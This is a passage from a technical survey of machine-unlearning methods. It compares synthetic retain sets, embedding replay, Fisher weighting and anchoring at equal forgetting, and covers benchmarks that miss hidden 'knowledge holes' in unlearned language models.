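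In another test, Alpaca-7B learned the same five tasks with and without rehearsing generated general instructions. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 21.1% to 8.8% without rehearsal but only to 19.7% with it. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 41.0% to 34.1% without rehearsal and to 37.1% with it. Rehearsal prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval but less than half of the loss on MMLU, perhaps because few of the instructions required academic knowledge. Rehearsing real instructions gave MMLU scores of 36.4% and 36.9%, no better than rehearsing generated ones.

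Huang and colleagues took their demonstrations from 1% of the old training data. New examples of the same tasks worked almost as well (52.5), so a developer could write the demonstrations by hand, but only for tasks they know the model should keep. The method doesn't filter out unwanted knowledge, because continual learning doesn't involve removing any.

### GUARD's synthetic retain set

The method in *GUARD* uses retain data to decide how strongly to unlearn each forget example. It computes the overlap $a_i = g_r\cdot g_i$ between the average retain gradient and the gradient of forget example $i$, and gives that example the weight

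$$\omega_i = n_f\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-a_j/\tau}}$$

where $n_f$ is the number of forget examples and $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. An example with high overlap would do more collateral damage, so it gets a lower weight. With two examples whose overlaps are 0 and 0.03, and the paper's setting of $\tau=0.03$, the weights are 1.46 and 0.54. If every example overlaps equally, the weights are all 1 and the method changes nothing.

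To replace the retain data in this calculation, the researchers had GPT-4 write new text for about $40. For TOFU, it invented 200 more authors and wrote 20 questions about each. For MUSE, it wrote news articles on subjects other than the political news to be forgotten, and fantasy stories about magical schools that used no Harry Potter names.

They checked these texts for overlap with the forget sets by comparing embeddings. The highest similarity between a synthetic text and a forgotten one was 0.68, while paraphrases typically score at least 0.92. They also had GPT-4 look for names or other entities from the forget set, and it found them in less than 3% of the texts. For TOFU's roughly 4,000 synthetic questions, that could still mean over a hundred were flagged.

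The table shows performance on the real retained material. The TOFU column measures overlap with the correct answers, and the MUSE columns measure retained knowledge.

| Method | TOFU | MUSE-News | MUSE-Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 78.5 | 37.2 | 24.3 |
| With GUARD, real retain set | 89.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| With GUARD, 20% of the retain set | 87.2 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| With GUARD, synthetic retain set | 86.1 | 46.5 | 47.0 |

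The synthetic text produced 70% to 81% of the improvement that real data did, with similar forgetting. But it replaced real data only in the attribution step, where the weights are calculated. Every run in the table also trained on the real retain set through NPO's retain loss.

Synthetic text can replace retain data more easily in attribution than in replay. Attribution needs only one average gradient, which can be nearly the same for invented authors as for TOFU's, while replay has to preserve individual facts and skills. Gradient ascent has no retain loss, so combining it with the weights GUARD computes from synthetic data would remove the need for real retain data, but *GUARD* doesn't report that combination. Even with weights from the real retain set, gradient ascent reduced the overlap on TOFU's retained answers from 98.6 in the original model to 22.4.

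### Replaying embeddings instead of inputs

*DISCERN* (Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) replays an image classifier's internal representations. The classifier has a backbone, which turns an image into an embedding, and one or more final layers, which choose the label. Before any deletion request, the method fits a probability distribution to the embeddings of each class and stores only the distribution's parameters. It chooses among five families of distribution because transformer embeddings tend to lie near the surface of a sphere, while those in convolutional networks are often closer to Gaussian.

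For each request, the method samples embeddings of the classes to keep and trains the final layers to still label them correctly. Real images of the forgotten class pass through the whole network. Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues removed 20 classes one after another from a vision transformer. Their method scored 0.797 on a measure that combines retained accuracy and forgetting, where 1 is perfect. The best method for removing all the classes at once scored 0.918 on that task but only 0.048 when it removed them in sequence. Modelling the distributions had no consistent advantage when all the classes were removed at once.

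Like *AIM*, the method needs statistics saved in advance. Its replay also protects only the layers after the backbone, because the sampled embeddings enter there and the replay loss doesn't directly constrain the backbone's weights. If the forgetting loss changes the backbone, real images will produce different embeddings, but the stored distributions will still describe the old ones.

### Amount or coverage?

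In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how much retain text their unlearning method needs. The method moves the model's internal states for hazardous text towards nearby states from retain text, and holds the states for retain text fixed in a higher layer. They removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B using 500 WikiText passages as the retain text, then repeated the experiment with smaller subsets. The total number of passages shown to the model, counting repeats, stayed the same, so with 25 passages it saw each one 20 times as often.

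The table gives accuracy on MMLU, on MMLU questions with hazardous terms inserted, and on MMLU questions that follow a hazardous question from WMDP. The original model scored 58.1, 61.1 and 55.9.

| Passages | MMLU | Hazardous terms inserted | After a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 41.8 |
| 250 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 52.0 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 50.1 |
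| 25 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 51.8 |

MMLU doesn't fall steadily as the sample shrinks, and the lowest score is at 250 passages, so most of the variation is probably noise. Some retained text still matters a great deal, because MMLU fell to 26.8 when Ling and colleagues removed the term that holds the model's states on retained text fixed. That term applies to every token, so even 25 passages supply many constraints.

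The last column rises as the sample shrinks, but this may not mean that less data is better, because Ling and colleagues don't report how much hazardous knowledge remained in these runs. In another of their experiments, a change that weakened forgetting also raised accuracy after a hazardous question, from 43.0 to 49.5.

All the subsets came from the same source, so the experiment tests the effect of the amount of text but not of its coverage. Twenty-five Wikipedia passages may preserve MMLU scores about as well as 500, but neither sample contains much code. The experiment also used real passages, and generated text could be more repetitive.

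The two-weight model shows why coverage can matter more than amount. Suppose the replay texts capture all of $b$'s curvature but only a share $s$ of $a$'s, so the replay loss is $\tfrac12(100s\,a^2+b^2)$ instead of the true $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$. The table shows the result of minimizing the replay loss while forgetting completely ($a+b=1$).

| Share of $a$'s curvature revealed | End point $(a,b)$ | True retained loss |
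|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 50 |
| 0.1% | (0.91, 0.09) | 41.3 |
| 1% | (0.5, 0.5) | 12.6 |
| 10% | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.83 |
| 100% | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.495 |

Replay that reveals only $b$'s curvature puts the whole change in $a$, causing damage of 50. Gradient ascent without replay ends at (0.5, 0.5) and does a quarter as much damage. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would still reveal nothing about $a$. A small amount of text that does reveal $a$'s curvature helps a lot, since revealing a tenth of that curvature avoids almost all the unnecessary damage.

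### Generated text can reteach the target

The original model still has the knowledge the developer wants to remove and may write it into the replay set. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) shows how well models can write out such knowledge when asked. Mistral wrote textbook-style forget sets on biosecurity and Harry Potter, and unlearning with them worked at least as well as with sets from GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3's own biosecurity set was less effective. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) argues mathematically that a model's own text is closer to its forget data than another model's text is, provided the forget and retain data are separable enough. This closeness helps when building a forget set but makes leakage into a replay set more likely.

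A small leak can undo much of the forgetting. Suppose the original model gives an unwanted answer with probability 0.9, and the forgetting loss trains it towards a distribution in which the answer has probability 0.01. If a share $\rho$ of the training weight on that prompt comes from leaked replay, and both losses are KL divergences from fixed targets, the model settles at

$$p = (1-\rho)\times 0.01 + \rho\times 0.9$$

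A leak of 1% gives a probability of 0.019, nearly double the intended value, and a leak of 10% gives 0.099.

Before unlearning, the developer can search the replay texts for names and phrases from the forget set, compare embeddings to catch paraphrases, and have another model judge borderline cases. An embedding comparison alone can miss one dangerous sentence in a long, otherwise harmless text.

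Training on even a clean replay set may restore the target knowledge. In the PTP-U experiments, repair on unrelated text brought back much of the hazardous knowledge when it ran without limits on that knowledge. The developer should therefore also measure target knowledge during training, using paraphrased questions, and reject updates that restore it.

A further test can help show whether removed knowledge returns because the replay set leaks it or because fine-tuning on any text can revive it. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the unlearned model on the replay set and another on the same amount of text about a distant subject. If the knowledge returns much faster in the first copy, the replay set probably contains or implies it.

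### Filtering can remove harmless neighbours

A strict filter prevents leaks but also discards the material closest to the target, where collateral damage tends to be greatest. If the developer removes every generated passage that mentions a virus, the replay set no longer protects knowledge of vaccines or hand-washing. *GUARD*'s synthetic news has a similar gap because it omits all politics. The gap matters little when the text is used only to set the weights of forget examples, but if the text were used for replay, other political news would be unprotected.

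Retain text far from the removed topic can fail to prevent some damage to general capability. In baseline results from Ling and colleagues, Zephyr-7B scored 56.5% on MMLU after RMU with WikiText as the retain data. Accuracy fell to 29.5% when a hazardous question preceded each MMLU question, although the correct answers were still harmless. Replaying text closer to the removed topic might have prevented some of this drop.

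A better filter tests whether a passage reveals the target. The developer can give the passage to a small model that doesn't know the target and ask it questions from the forget set. If the passage doesn't improve the model's answers, the developer can keep it, even if it shares vocabulary with the forgotten material. If only a few words in a passage reveal the target, the developer can exclude those tokens from the replay loss and keep the rest, much as SHRED does within the forget text.

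A person or another model can check the filter by sorting a random sample of the rejected passages into harmful and harmless. If many are harmless, the filter is too broad. The developer can then ask the original model harmless questions about neighbouring subjects, keep some of these questions out of training, and use them to measure the KL divergence between the answers of the original and unlearned models. A much higher divergence on these questions than on questions about distant subjects suggests that the replay set failed to protect some neighbouring subjects.

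### Rare abilities seldom appear

Random samples consist mostly of what a model writes often, so they can miss rare skills. If a skill appears in a share $p$ of generated texts, the probability that none of $n$ samples contains it is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. A skill that appears once in 100,000 texts has a 90% chance of being absent from 10,000 samples and a 37% chance of being absent from 100,000. Sampling only likely tokens makes rare material even rarer, and choosing the most typical examples from each cluster may do the same.

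Replay can also weaken rare knowledge that the replayed text doesn't contain. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that training a model on its own unprompted text improved its abilities and reduced verbatim recall of its training data, without any forget set. The paper attributes this to common patterns competing with memorised sequences for the same capacity. That competition might also weaken rare facts worth keeping.

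To estimate how much the sample misses, the developer can sort the generated prompts into narrow kinds and count the kinds that appear only once. Dividing that count by the total number of prompts gives the Good-Turing estimate, which is roughly the probability that the next prompt will be of a new kind. If 300 of 10,000 prompts are the only one of their kind, about 3% of further prompts would be of kinds the replay set lacks. The estimate covers only what this sampling method can produce, so it misses any skill that appears only in response to a specific prompt.

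The developer needs a list of those skills, with some prompts for each. It could include arithmetic with long numbers, less common programming languages and translation between particular languages. These prompts can be a small share of the replay set, as in the two-weight example. The developer should keep some prompts for each skill out of training and compare the two models on them during unlearning, because further training may not repair a gap discovered afterwards.

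## Comparing the methods at equal forgetting

Anchoring, Fisher weighting and replay all tend to reduce damage but also slow forgetting. At a strong enough setting, any of them leaves the model almost unchanged, with the target knowledge still in place. A fair comparison therefore measures retained loss in models that have forgotten the same amount.

### How a mismatch misleads

In the two-weight model, the retained loss is $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$ and forgetting is complete when $a+b=1$. The table gives the retained loss at three levels of forgetting. Early stopping means training on the forgetting loss alone until forgetting reaches the given level.

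| Forgetting, $a+b$ | Early stopping | Uniform anchoring | EWC with the correct Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 0.50 |

EWC does less damage than anchoring at every level of forgetting, but comparing final losses alone can hide this. If a researcher runs anchoring with a strong penalty and EWC with a weak one, anchoring ends in the top row with a loss of 0.28 and EWC ends in the bottom row with 0.50. Anchoring's loss is lower only because the anchored model has completed just 15% of the forgetting.

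In *Learning to Unlearn*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to give new, arbitrary labels to 64 of its training images. Adding a penalty on weight changes raised accuracy on the remaining images from 83.4% to 94.8%, but it also cut the share of target images that took the new label from 99.4% to 53.8%. The accuracy gain may therefore come entirely from learning fewer of the new labels.

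### Matching the models

A researcher can avoid the error as follows:

1. Before running anything, choose a measure of target knowledge and a level to reach, such as an average probability of 10% for the forgotten answers to paraphrased questions.
2. Run each method at several penalty strengths and learning rates, and test the model often during training.
3. Compare the retained loss of the first checkpoint in each run that reaches the chosen level.
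4. Include runs with the same forgetting loss and no protection, as an early-stopping baseline.
5. Repeat at other levels of forgetting and with other random seeds.

Plotting retained loss against target knowledge for every checkpoint gives a trade-off curve for each method. If two curves cross, the better method depends on how much knowledge the developer needs to remove.

*Compared to What?* (2026) uses a similar rule, fixed before the experiments began. A checkpoint qualifies if accuracy on the forget set is at most 15%, accuracy on the retain set is at least 80% of the starting model's, and perplexity on generic sentences is at most 1.2 times the starting model's. Perplexity is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. The experimenters tested their models every 20 or 40 steps and kept the earliest checkpoint that qualified. A developer without retain data could still apply the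 limits on forget accuracy and perplexity. The experimenters also dropped any random seed that never produced a qualifying checkpoint, which can make an unstable method look reliable unless they report how many seeds they dropped.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, match models on retention instead. After unlearning, they mix the new weights $\theta$ with the original ones:

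$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

They choose the largest $\alpha$ that preserves a set share of the original score on retained data and compare how much target knowledge is left. Their score is extraction strength, the share of a text that the model can complete correctly from the shortest sufficient opening.

Before mixing, gradient ascent removed more of the target and NPO kept more of everything else, so neither was clearly better. After mixing, gradient ascent did better at removing 1% of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B, with an extraction strength on the target of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for NPO. NPO did better at removing 5%, with 0.11, compared with 0.70 for gradient ascent and 0.77 before unlearning. Part of the difference comes from NPO's retain loss, which gradient ascent lacked. The retained scores in the 5% case also didn't match exactly, at 0.78 for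 gradient ascent and 0.72 for NPO.

Mixing can also match models on forgetting, and this requires no retain data. The developer takes the smallest $\alpha$ at which the forget-set score reaches the target. Scores changed smoothly with $\alpha$ in these TOFU tests, but the image generator in the anchoring experiments kept drawing a removed concept over much of the range of $\alpha$ and then changed abruptly, so it is worth testing many values.

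Early stopping is a strong baseline. Wang and colleagues applied it to gradient ascent with a KL retain term while removing knowledge of 5% of the authors from Llama-2-7B. It raised extraction strength on retained data from 0.72 to 0.79 and lowered it on the target from 0.10 to 0.02, improving both retention and forgetting without a new penalty term. The gains were smaller with 10% of the authors. These runs used retain data in both training and tuning, so a developer without retain data might not do as well.

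Plain gradient ascent leaves the developer little time to stop training. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that retained loss explodes within tens of steps, and that utility had fallen to zero by the checkpoint it evaluated. A developer who tests the model only once per pass through the forget set could miss every usable checkpoint.

### Retain data in the choice of settings

A method that uses no retain data in training can still depend on it to choose the penalty strength, the learning rate and the stopping point.

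The two-weight model shows how much information this can add. Suppose a method uses no information about which weight matters, and eleven settings of it end at $a=0, 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$, with $b=1-a$. All eleven models have completely forgotten the target, and their average retained loss is 17.7. A researcher who measures retained loss will pick $a=0$ and report 0.5, but a developer who picks a setting at random would expect a loss 35 times as high. The training used no retain data, but the researcher's selection supplied the information about curvature that the method lacked.

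Comparing at equal forgetting matters because unlearning methods are sensitive to their hyperparameters. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) found that all its baselines needed extensive tuning of the learning rate to avoid minimal forgetting or a collapse in utility. *Unlearning That Lasts* notes that raising the learning rate or the weight on the forgetting loss readily lowers accuracy on the target but often breaks the model.

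SHRED trains only on the forget set, but Hu and colleagues chose its main settings, including the share of tokens to demote, by measuring utility. They also compared six batch sizes and found that small batches preserved utility better. The defaults may well suit other models, but they list as a limitation that the demoted share needs careful tuning, which a developer can't do without some measure of retained ability.

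Cha and colleagues stop training when the model misclassifies every target image, a rule that needs only the forget set. They keep the penalty strength at 1 on all three of their main datasets. But they use 20 synthetic examples per image on one dataset and 200 on the others, so a developer with a new model would still have to choose that number.

Methods that train with retain data usually also use it to select settings or checkpoints. Dolgova and Stich choose the setting with the lowest accuracy on the deleted images, among those that keep accuracy above 90% on all retained images and above 70% on retained images of the affected class. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* selects the checkpoint where the retain score minus the forget score is highest.

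A combined score of this kind doesn't compare models at equal forgetting. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) also uses the difference between extraction strengths on retained and forgotten data. In its test on 5% of the TOFU authors, SimNPO scored 0.568 and NPO 0.543. SimNPO kept more of the retained data (0.689 against 0.644), but it also left more of the target data extractable (0.121 against 0.100). The score gives equal weight to forgetting and retention, which may not suit someone removing hazardous knowledge.

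*OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmarking framework, recommends tuning only on measures that a developer could obtain in practice, which are forgetting on the target data and general utility. It rules out comparison with a retrained model during tuning. A developer without retain data can measure general utility with public tests, though these may miss damage to knowledge closely related to the target.

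Developers can also choose settings by doing a practice removal. *LACUNA* (2026), a test bed built on models that contain known personal details, tunes each method by removing driver's licence numbers while keeping email addresses, and uses this pair of fields only for validation. A developer could do something similar by teaching a copy of the model some invented facts, removing half of them, and measuring the damage to the other half. The settings transfer only if the real target behaves like the invented facts, but facts learned in fine-tuning are probably easier to remove than knowledge from the original training.

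Papers on forget-only methods should therefore state what data went into choosing the settings as well as into training. Reporting the score at settings fixed in advance, or chosen using only the forget set, would also be useful.

### Fisher weights against uniform weights

*FIRM* (Shah, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful test of Fisher weighting, but in a different setting, where separate organisations hold the forget and retain data and can't share them. Each organisation trains a low-rank adapter and sends it to a central server, along with the Fisher information for its own data. The server merges the adapters one weight at a time, counting each adapter in proportion to its Fisher information for that weight. It ignores all but the highest 10% of Fisher values in each weight matrix.

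The table compares this with three uses of uniform weights, all on Zephyr-7B. Each cell gives accuracy on WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and MMLU.

| What the comparison holds equal | Fisher weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scale setting only | 42.4 / 31.9 / 48.3 | 24.8 / 25.9 / 24.5 |
| Forgetting, with uniform weights on all parameters | 45.6 / 34.9 / 51.3 | 45.8 / 34.8 / 48.6 |
| Selected parameters and size of update | 43.0 / 32.8 / 49.8 | 43.0 / 32.6 / 49.9 |

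The two models in the top row are not comparable, because the uniform version changed far more parameters and reduced hazardous knowledge to the level of guessing. Fisher weighting's apparent advantage of almost 24 points on MMLU shrinks to 2.8 points when the models are matched on forgetting. In the bottom row, both versions change the same parameters by the same overall amount, and the advantage disappears. Uniform weights score 0.18 points higher on MMLU, a difference of about 25 of its 14,042 questions.

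Shah and colleagues ran this last comparison at ten scales, and neither version was consistently better. When they matched the models on cybersecurity alone, continuous Fisher weights did better at some scales. Both versions used Fisher information to select the parameters, however, so it may still be useful for deciding which ones to change.

The weights in this control determine how much each adapter counts in the merge, whereas EWC penalises movement. Another part of *FIRM* is closer to EWC. After merging, the server can shrink the change $\Delta_j$ to each weight according to its Fisher information $F_j$ on the retain data:

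$$\Delta_j' = \frac{\Delta_j}{1+\lambda F_j}$$

If every $F_j$ were the same, Fisher-weighted shrinkage would scale down the whole update, much as uniform anchoring does. Comparing it with a smaller overall update therefore tests Fisher-weighted shrinkage against uniform shrinkage.

At a fixed scale, the strongest shrinkage raised MMLU from 48.2% to 53.5%, but accuracy on hazardous biology also rose, from 43.0% to 55.1%. Shah and colleagues then found seven pairs of models whose biology and cybersecurity scores each differed by at most half a point. In the four pairs with the least forgetting, Fisher-weighted shrinkage lowered MMLU by 0.03 to 0.11 points. In the other three, it raised MMLU by 0.2, 0.7 and 1.7 points. The benefit seems to appear only when forgetting is strong, and it is much smaller than the gain at a fixed scale.

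These conditions should have favoured Fisher weighting. The retain data consisted of 600 MMLU questions, so the Fisher information came from the same kind of material as the test. A developer without retain data would have to estimate it from less suitable text. However, the estimates used only 20 sequences and one number per weight, so more accurate methods, such as K-FAC, might work better. *FIRM* also does not report how results vary across random seeds.

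*FIRM* also shows why methods should be compared at a recall level above zero. When Llama-3-8B was made to forget the Harry Potter books, *FIRM* scored 58.6% on MMLU at zero recall, against 57.5% for an earlier merging method. But the earlier method was tested at a scale of 0.1, where recall was 5.5 and MMLU 59.6%, and next at 0.2, where recall was zero. A scale between the two might have reached zero recall with a higher MMLU score.

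### Regularisation and replay side by side

Cha and colleagues combine weight importance with synthetic examples, using only the classifier and the images to forget. The synthetic examples are adversarial copies of the target images, like those in the speech-emotion experiments, and replaying them helps preserve class boundaries near those images.

Their penalty uses an importance score $\Omega_i$, scaled from 0 to 1, for how strongly each weight affects the model's outputs on the forget set. It then protects the weights that matter least there:

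$$\sum_i (1-\Omega_i)\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

This reverses EWC's rule, but it still can't distinguish a weight that serves only the target from one that serves everything.

The table shows accuracy on the remaining training images after each method made the model forget 128 images. Accuracy on those 128 was zero in every unlearned model, so gradient ascent is the early-stopping baseline.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
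|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.6 | 100.0 | 87.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.1 | 11.6 | 19.3 |
| With synthetic examples | 53.5 | 76.3 | 66.3 |
| With synthetic examples and importance penalty | 54.5 | 82.9 | 74.1 |

Synthetic examples preserved 46 to 65 points, and adding the penalty preserved another 1 to 8. The main results include no run with the penalty alone, so it might have preserved much more without the synthetic examples. Zero accuracy is also a coarse criterion for equal forgetting, because one model may barely misclassify the images while another misclassifies them with great confidence.

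Replay also helped more than EWC in Selective Amnesia and in the rehearsal experiments on Llama-2-7B, although neither team tuned all the methods equally. Better curvature estimates can still help. CurvDelta usually preserved general knowledge better than replay of the same web text, and PTP-U worked best when it combined curvature-guided edits with repair.

Replaying earlier data does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities either. In *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025) tested several unlearning methods with a buffer of stored images from earlier tasks. With every method, removing one task still sharply reduced accuracy on another. Accuracy partly recovered when the model learned its next task while replaying the buffer, but later removals lowered it again.

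No published experiment appears to compare anchoring, EWC and synthetic replay by removing the same knowledge from a language model with each, at equal forgetting and with all settings chosen without retain data. Existing benchmarks would be enough to run one.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the options in practice. In *FIRM*, computing Fisher information took each organisation 16 minutes for 20 short texts, while training the adapter took 38 seconds. Peak memory rose from 19.7 to 38.4 gigabytes, partly because two copies of the model were loaded at once.

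| Method | Data needed | Memory and compute | What it protects | Typical failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Forget set | No extra memory, frequent tests | Everything, by limiting the change | Misses a sudden collapse | Moderate, mostly with a retain loss |
| Uniform anchoring | Forget set | A copy of the original weights | All weights equally | Reduces forgetting along with damage | Good for repeated requests to an image generator, weak for a single request |
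| EWC | Text like the knowledge to keep, or saved Fisher information | Two extra numbers per weight, plus a pass over the text | Weights that matter for that text | Misses combinations of weights | Weak, with little or no gain at equal forgetting |
| K-FAC projection | Same as EWC | About two extra numbers per weight in a square layer | Combinations of weights that matter for that text | Leaves rare facts and perhaps arithmetic exposed | Moderate, but only with retain data |
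| Synthetic replay | Prompts and generated answers | A frozen model or stored predictions, and up to about twice the training compute | Abilities that the prompts elicit | Misses rare skills or reteaches the target | Moderate, mostly from outside language-model unlearning |

The best order of choices depends on which of the four data situations applies. Nobody has tested these orders directly, so they are only starting points.

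When a developer has only the model and the forget set, the choice of forgetting loss matters most. The developer should choose a loss that tapers off or has a sensible end point, preserve the original predictions on predictable tokens as SHRED does, and keep the first checkpoint that reaches the forgetting target. A uniform anchor is worth adding when many requests will follow. Fisher information from the forget set should be the last option, because it may protect the weights that need to change.

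If the developer can also generate text, they should try replay before any weight penalty. They should keep some of the generated text out of training and use it to choose the penalty strength and stopping point. The next method to try is K-FAC projection, computed on the same generated text, if the model's predictions on the held-out part still change too much. If another model writes the prompts, the original model should still write the answers.

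Public text allows the same approach with less risk of leaking the target, but general text alone is a poor choice. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* compared retain examples nearest to the forget set with random and most distant ones, and found that only the nearest gave its method the information needed to prevent collateral damage. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses harmless academic writing as its nearby text when it removes hazardous knowledge. The developer should look for such nearby text first, then add general text, and generate examples of any skills still missing.

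If someone saved statistics before the retain data disappeared, the developer should subtract the forget set's share and use the rest to restrain the update. K-FAC factors are preferable to a single number per weight if both exist. Generated replay comes next, because saved curvature describes the retained loss only near the original weights. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* finds that curvature-based unlearning has a lower error than a simpler method that stores almost nothing, and proposes a hybrid to reduce storage. An organisation that still has its retain data can also prepare by doing a practice removal now and saving the settings that worked.

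## Whether standard benchmarks detect the damage

Comparing methods at equal forgetting requires a reliable measure of what the model has lost. Most papers use MMLU or a similar public test. But a model can keep its MMLU score while losing most of what it knew about one subject, or even the ability to write a coherent sentence.

### Why an average can stay level

Suppose a share $w_k$ of a test's questions covers subject $k$, and accuracy on those questions changes by $\Delta a_k$. The overall score changes by

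$$\Delta A = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta a_k$$

A test might have 14,000 questions, 140 of them about viruses. If the original model gets 70% of the virus questions right and can only guess after unlearning, its accuracy on them falls to 25%. That is 63 fewer correct answers, but the overall score falls by only 0.45 points because virus questions make up 1% of the test. Most developers would accept that drop. The loss on the retained couches barely affected overall accuracy for the same reason. If a test has no questions on the damaged subject, the loss doesn't affect the score at all.

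The multiple-choice format can hide damage even when the test covers the right subject. Evaluators often compare the logits of the letters A, B, C and D, and count the highest as the model's answer. Suppose the correct letter has a logit of 10, the other three letters have 8, and a meaningless symbol has 2. Unlearning then lowers the logits of all four letters by 15 and leaves the symbol's unchanged. The correct letter still has the highest logit of the four, so the answer is marked correct. But if the model had to write its answer, it would produce the symbol more than 99% of the time.

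Longer answers also give the model more chances to go wrong. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of spoiling the answer, 82% of 200-token solutions will be unspoiled. If the chance rises to 1%, only 13% will be. The same rise would hardly change the score on a multiple-choice test that needs only one token per answer.

### Knowledge holes

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looks for losses that standard tests miss. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question, with an answer outside the forget set, that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly.

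The four methods tested all train on retain data. LLMU combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retain data, and trains the model to give irrelevant answers to the forget prompts. GAKL is gradient ascent with a KL term on retain data, and NPOGD is NPO with ordinary training on retain data. These three were used to remove 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The fourth method, RMU, was tested on a published version of Zephyr-7B from which it had removed knowledge of hazardous biology.

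Ko and colleagues created one set of questions without reference to any unlearned model. They had a language model take keywords from the forget examples and write harmless questions about them. If a forget example explained how to mix chemicals into a bomb, the harmless question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that the forget set might help answer. For RMU, this left 105 of 1,000 questions.

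Ko and colleagues found the other set of questions by reinforcement learning. A second language model wrote questions, the unlearned model answered them, and a judge model scored the result. The question writer earned 10 points for a valid question that the unlearned model answered with gibberish, fewer points if the answer was better, and none for an invalid question. It also earned rewards for variety. They kept only the questions that had earned the full 10 points, then removed near-duplicates and questions that overlapped with the forget set.

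One column of the table shows the share of answers that received the lowest quality score, 1 out of 10, after unlearning. The other columns show scores before and after unlearning. ARC-Easy is a multiple-choice science test, and MT-Bench uses a language model to grade written answers out of 10.

| Method | Adjacent questions | Searched questions | MMLU | ARC-Easy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
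| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 0.535 → 0.512 | 0.799 → 0.692 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 0.535 → 0.516 | 0.799 → 0.725 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 0.535 → 0.536 | 0.799 → 0.770 | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 0.585 → 0.574 | 0.813 → 0.812 | 7.26 → 6.96 |

None of the original models' answers to the adjacent questions got the lowest score, and at most 1% of their answers to the searched questions did. After GAKL, the model answered a question about how to recognise an edible mushroom by repeating the word "here". After RMU, it wrote nonsense when asked how virology relates to other sciences.

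The 98.7% means that the model failed 74 of 75 questions, which Ko and colleagues had selected because the model had already failed them. The search shows that an automated method can find such questions, but it doesn't show how often users would ask them, so the 98.7% doesn't measure how often the model fails in everyday use.

The adjacent questions are better evidence about ordinary use, because nobody chose them based on the answers they got. After RMU, the model failed on 48 of the 105, although its MMLU score fell by only 1.1 points. Given the sample size, the true failure rate for similar questions is probably between 36% and 55%.

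Standard tests showed some damage from the methods other than RMU. ARC-Easy scores fell by almost 11 points after LLMU, and MT-Bench scores fell by about a quarter. RMU is the clearest case of hidden damage, perhaps because its damage is narrower. The searched questions for RMU were mostly about viruses, vaccines and diagnosis, while those for the other three methods also covered cooking, history, folklore and entertainment.

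Earlier checkpoints of LLMU show how suddenly the damage can appear. After 600 steps, the model still gave harmful answers to 4% of the forget prompts, and only 0.6% of its answers to adjacent questions received the lowest score. After 740 steps, it gave no harmful answers to the forget prompts, but 38.5% of its adjacent answers received the lowest score. With 50 forget prompts, 4% is two answers, so most of the damage to adjacent knowledge occurred while only two more answers became refusals or non-answers. Stopping at 600 steps would have reduced the damage but not eliminated it, because the search could still find failures at that checkpoint.

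Most of these runs trained low-rank adapters, but Ko and colleagues also repeated LLMU with full training and three random seeds. On average, 24% of adjacent answers and 61% of searched answers received the lowest score, while the MT-Bench score barely changed (6.70 to 6.62). Two other judge models gave similar results. The damage to adjacent questions varied widely between seeds, so one run is weak evidence about a method.

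### Attempts to repair the holes

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by training it further on the questions they had found. One version used ordinary training on good answers, and the other used a KL term relative to the original model. They then ran a new search. The table gives the share of harmful answers to the forget prompts, followed by the shares of lowest-score answers to the three sets of questions.

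| Model | Harmful answers | Adjacent questions | Searched questions used in repair | Newly searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 0% | 38.5% | not applicable | 89.4% |
| Repaired with ordinary training | 10% | 0% | 10.6% | 65.5% |
| Repaired with a KL term | 90% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% |

The KL repair came closest to fixing the damage, but it also brought back most of the harmful answers, so it appears to have undone the unlearning. Ordinary training brought back fewer of them, but the new search still found many failures.

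The researchers also added the questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the original model. After each of three rounds, they searched for new failures and used some of them in the next round. The model gave no harmful answers in any round. The share of adjacent questions whose answers got the lowest score went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2% and finally to 27.6%. For questions found in each new search, the share stayed between 87% and 95%.

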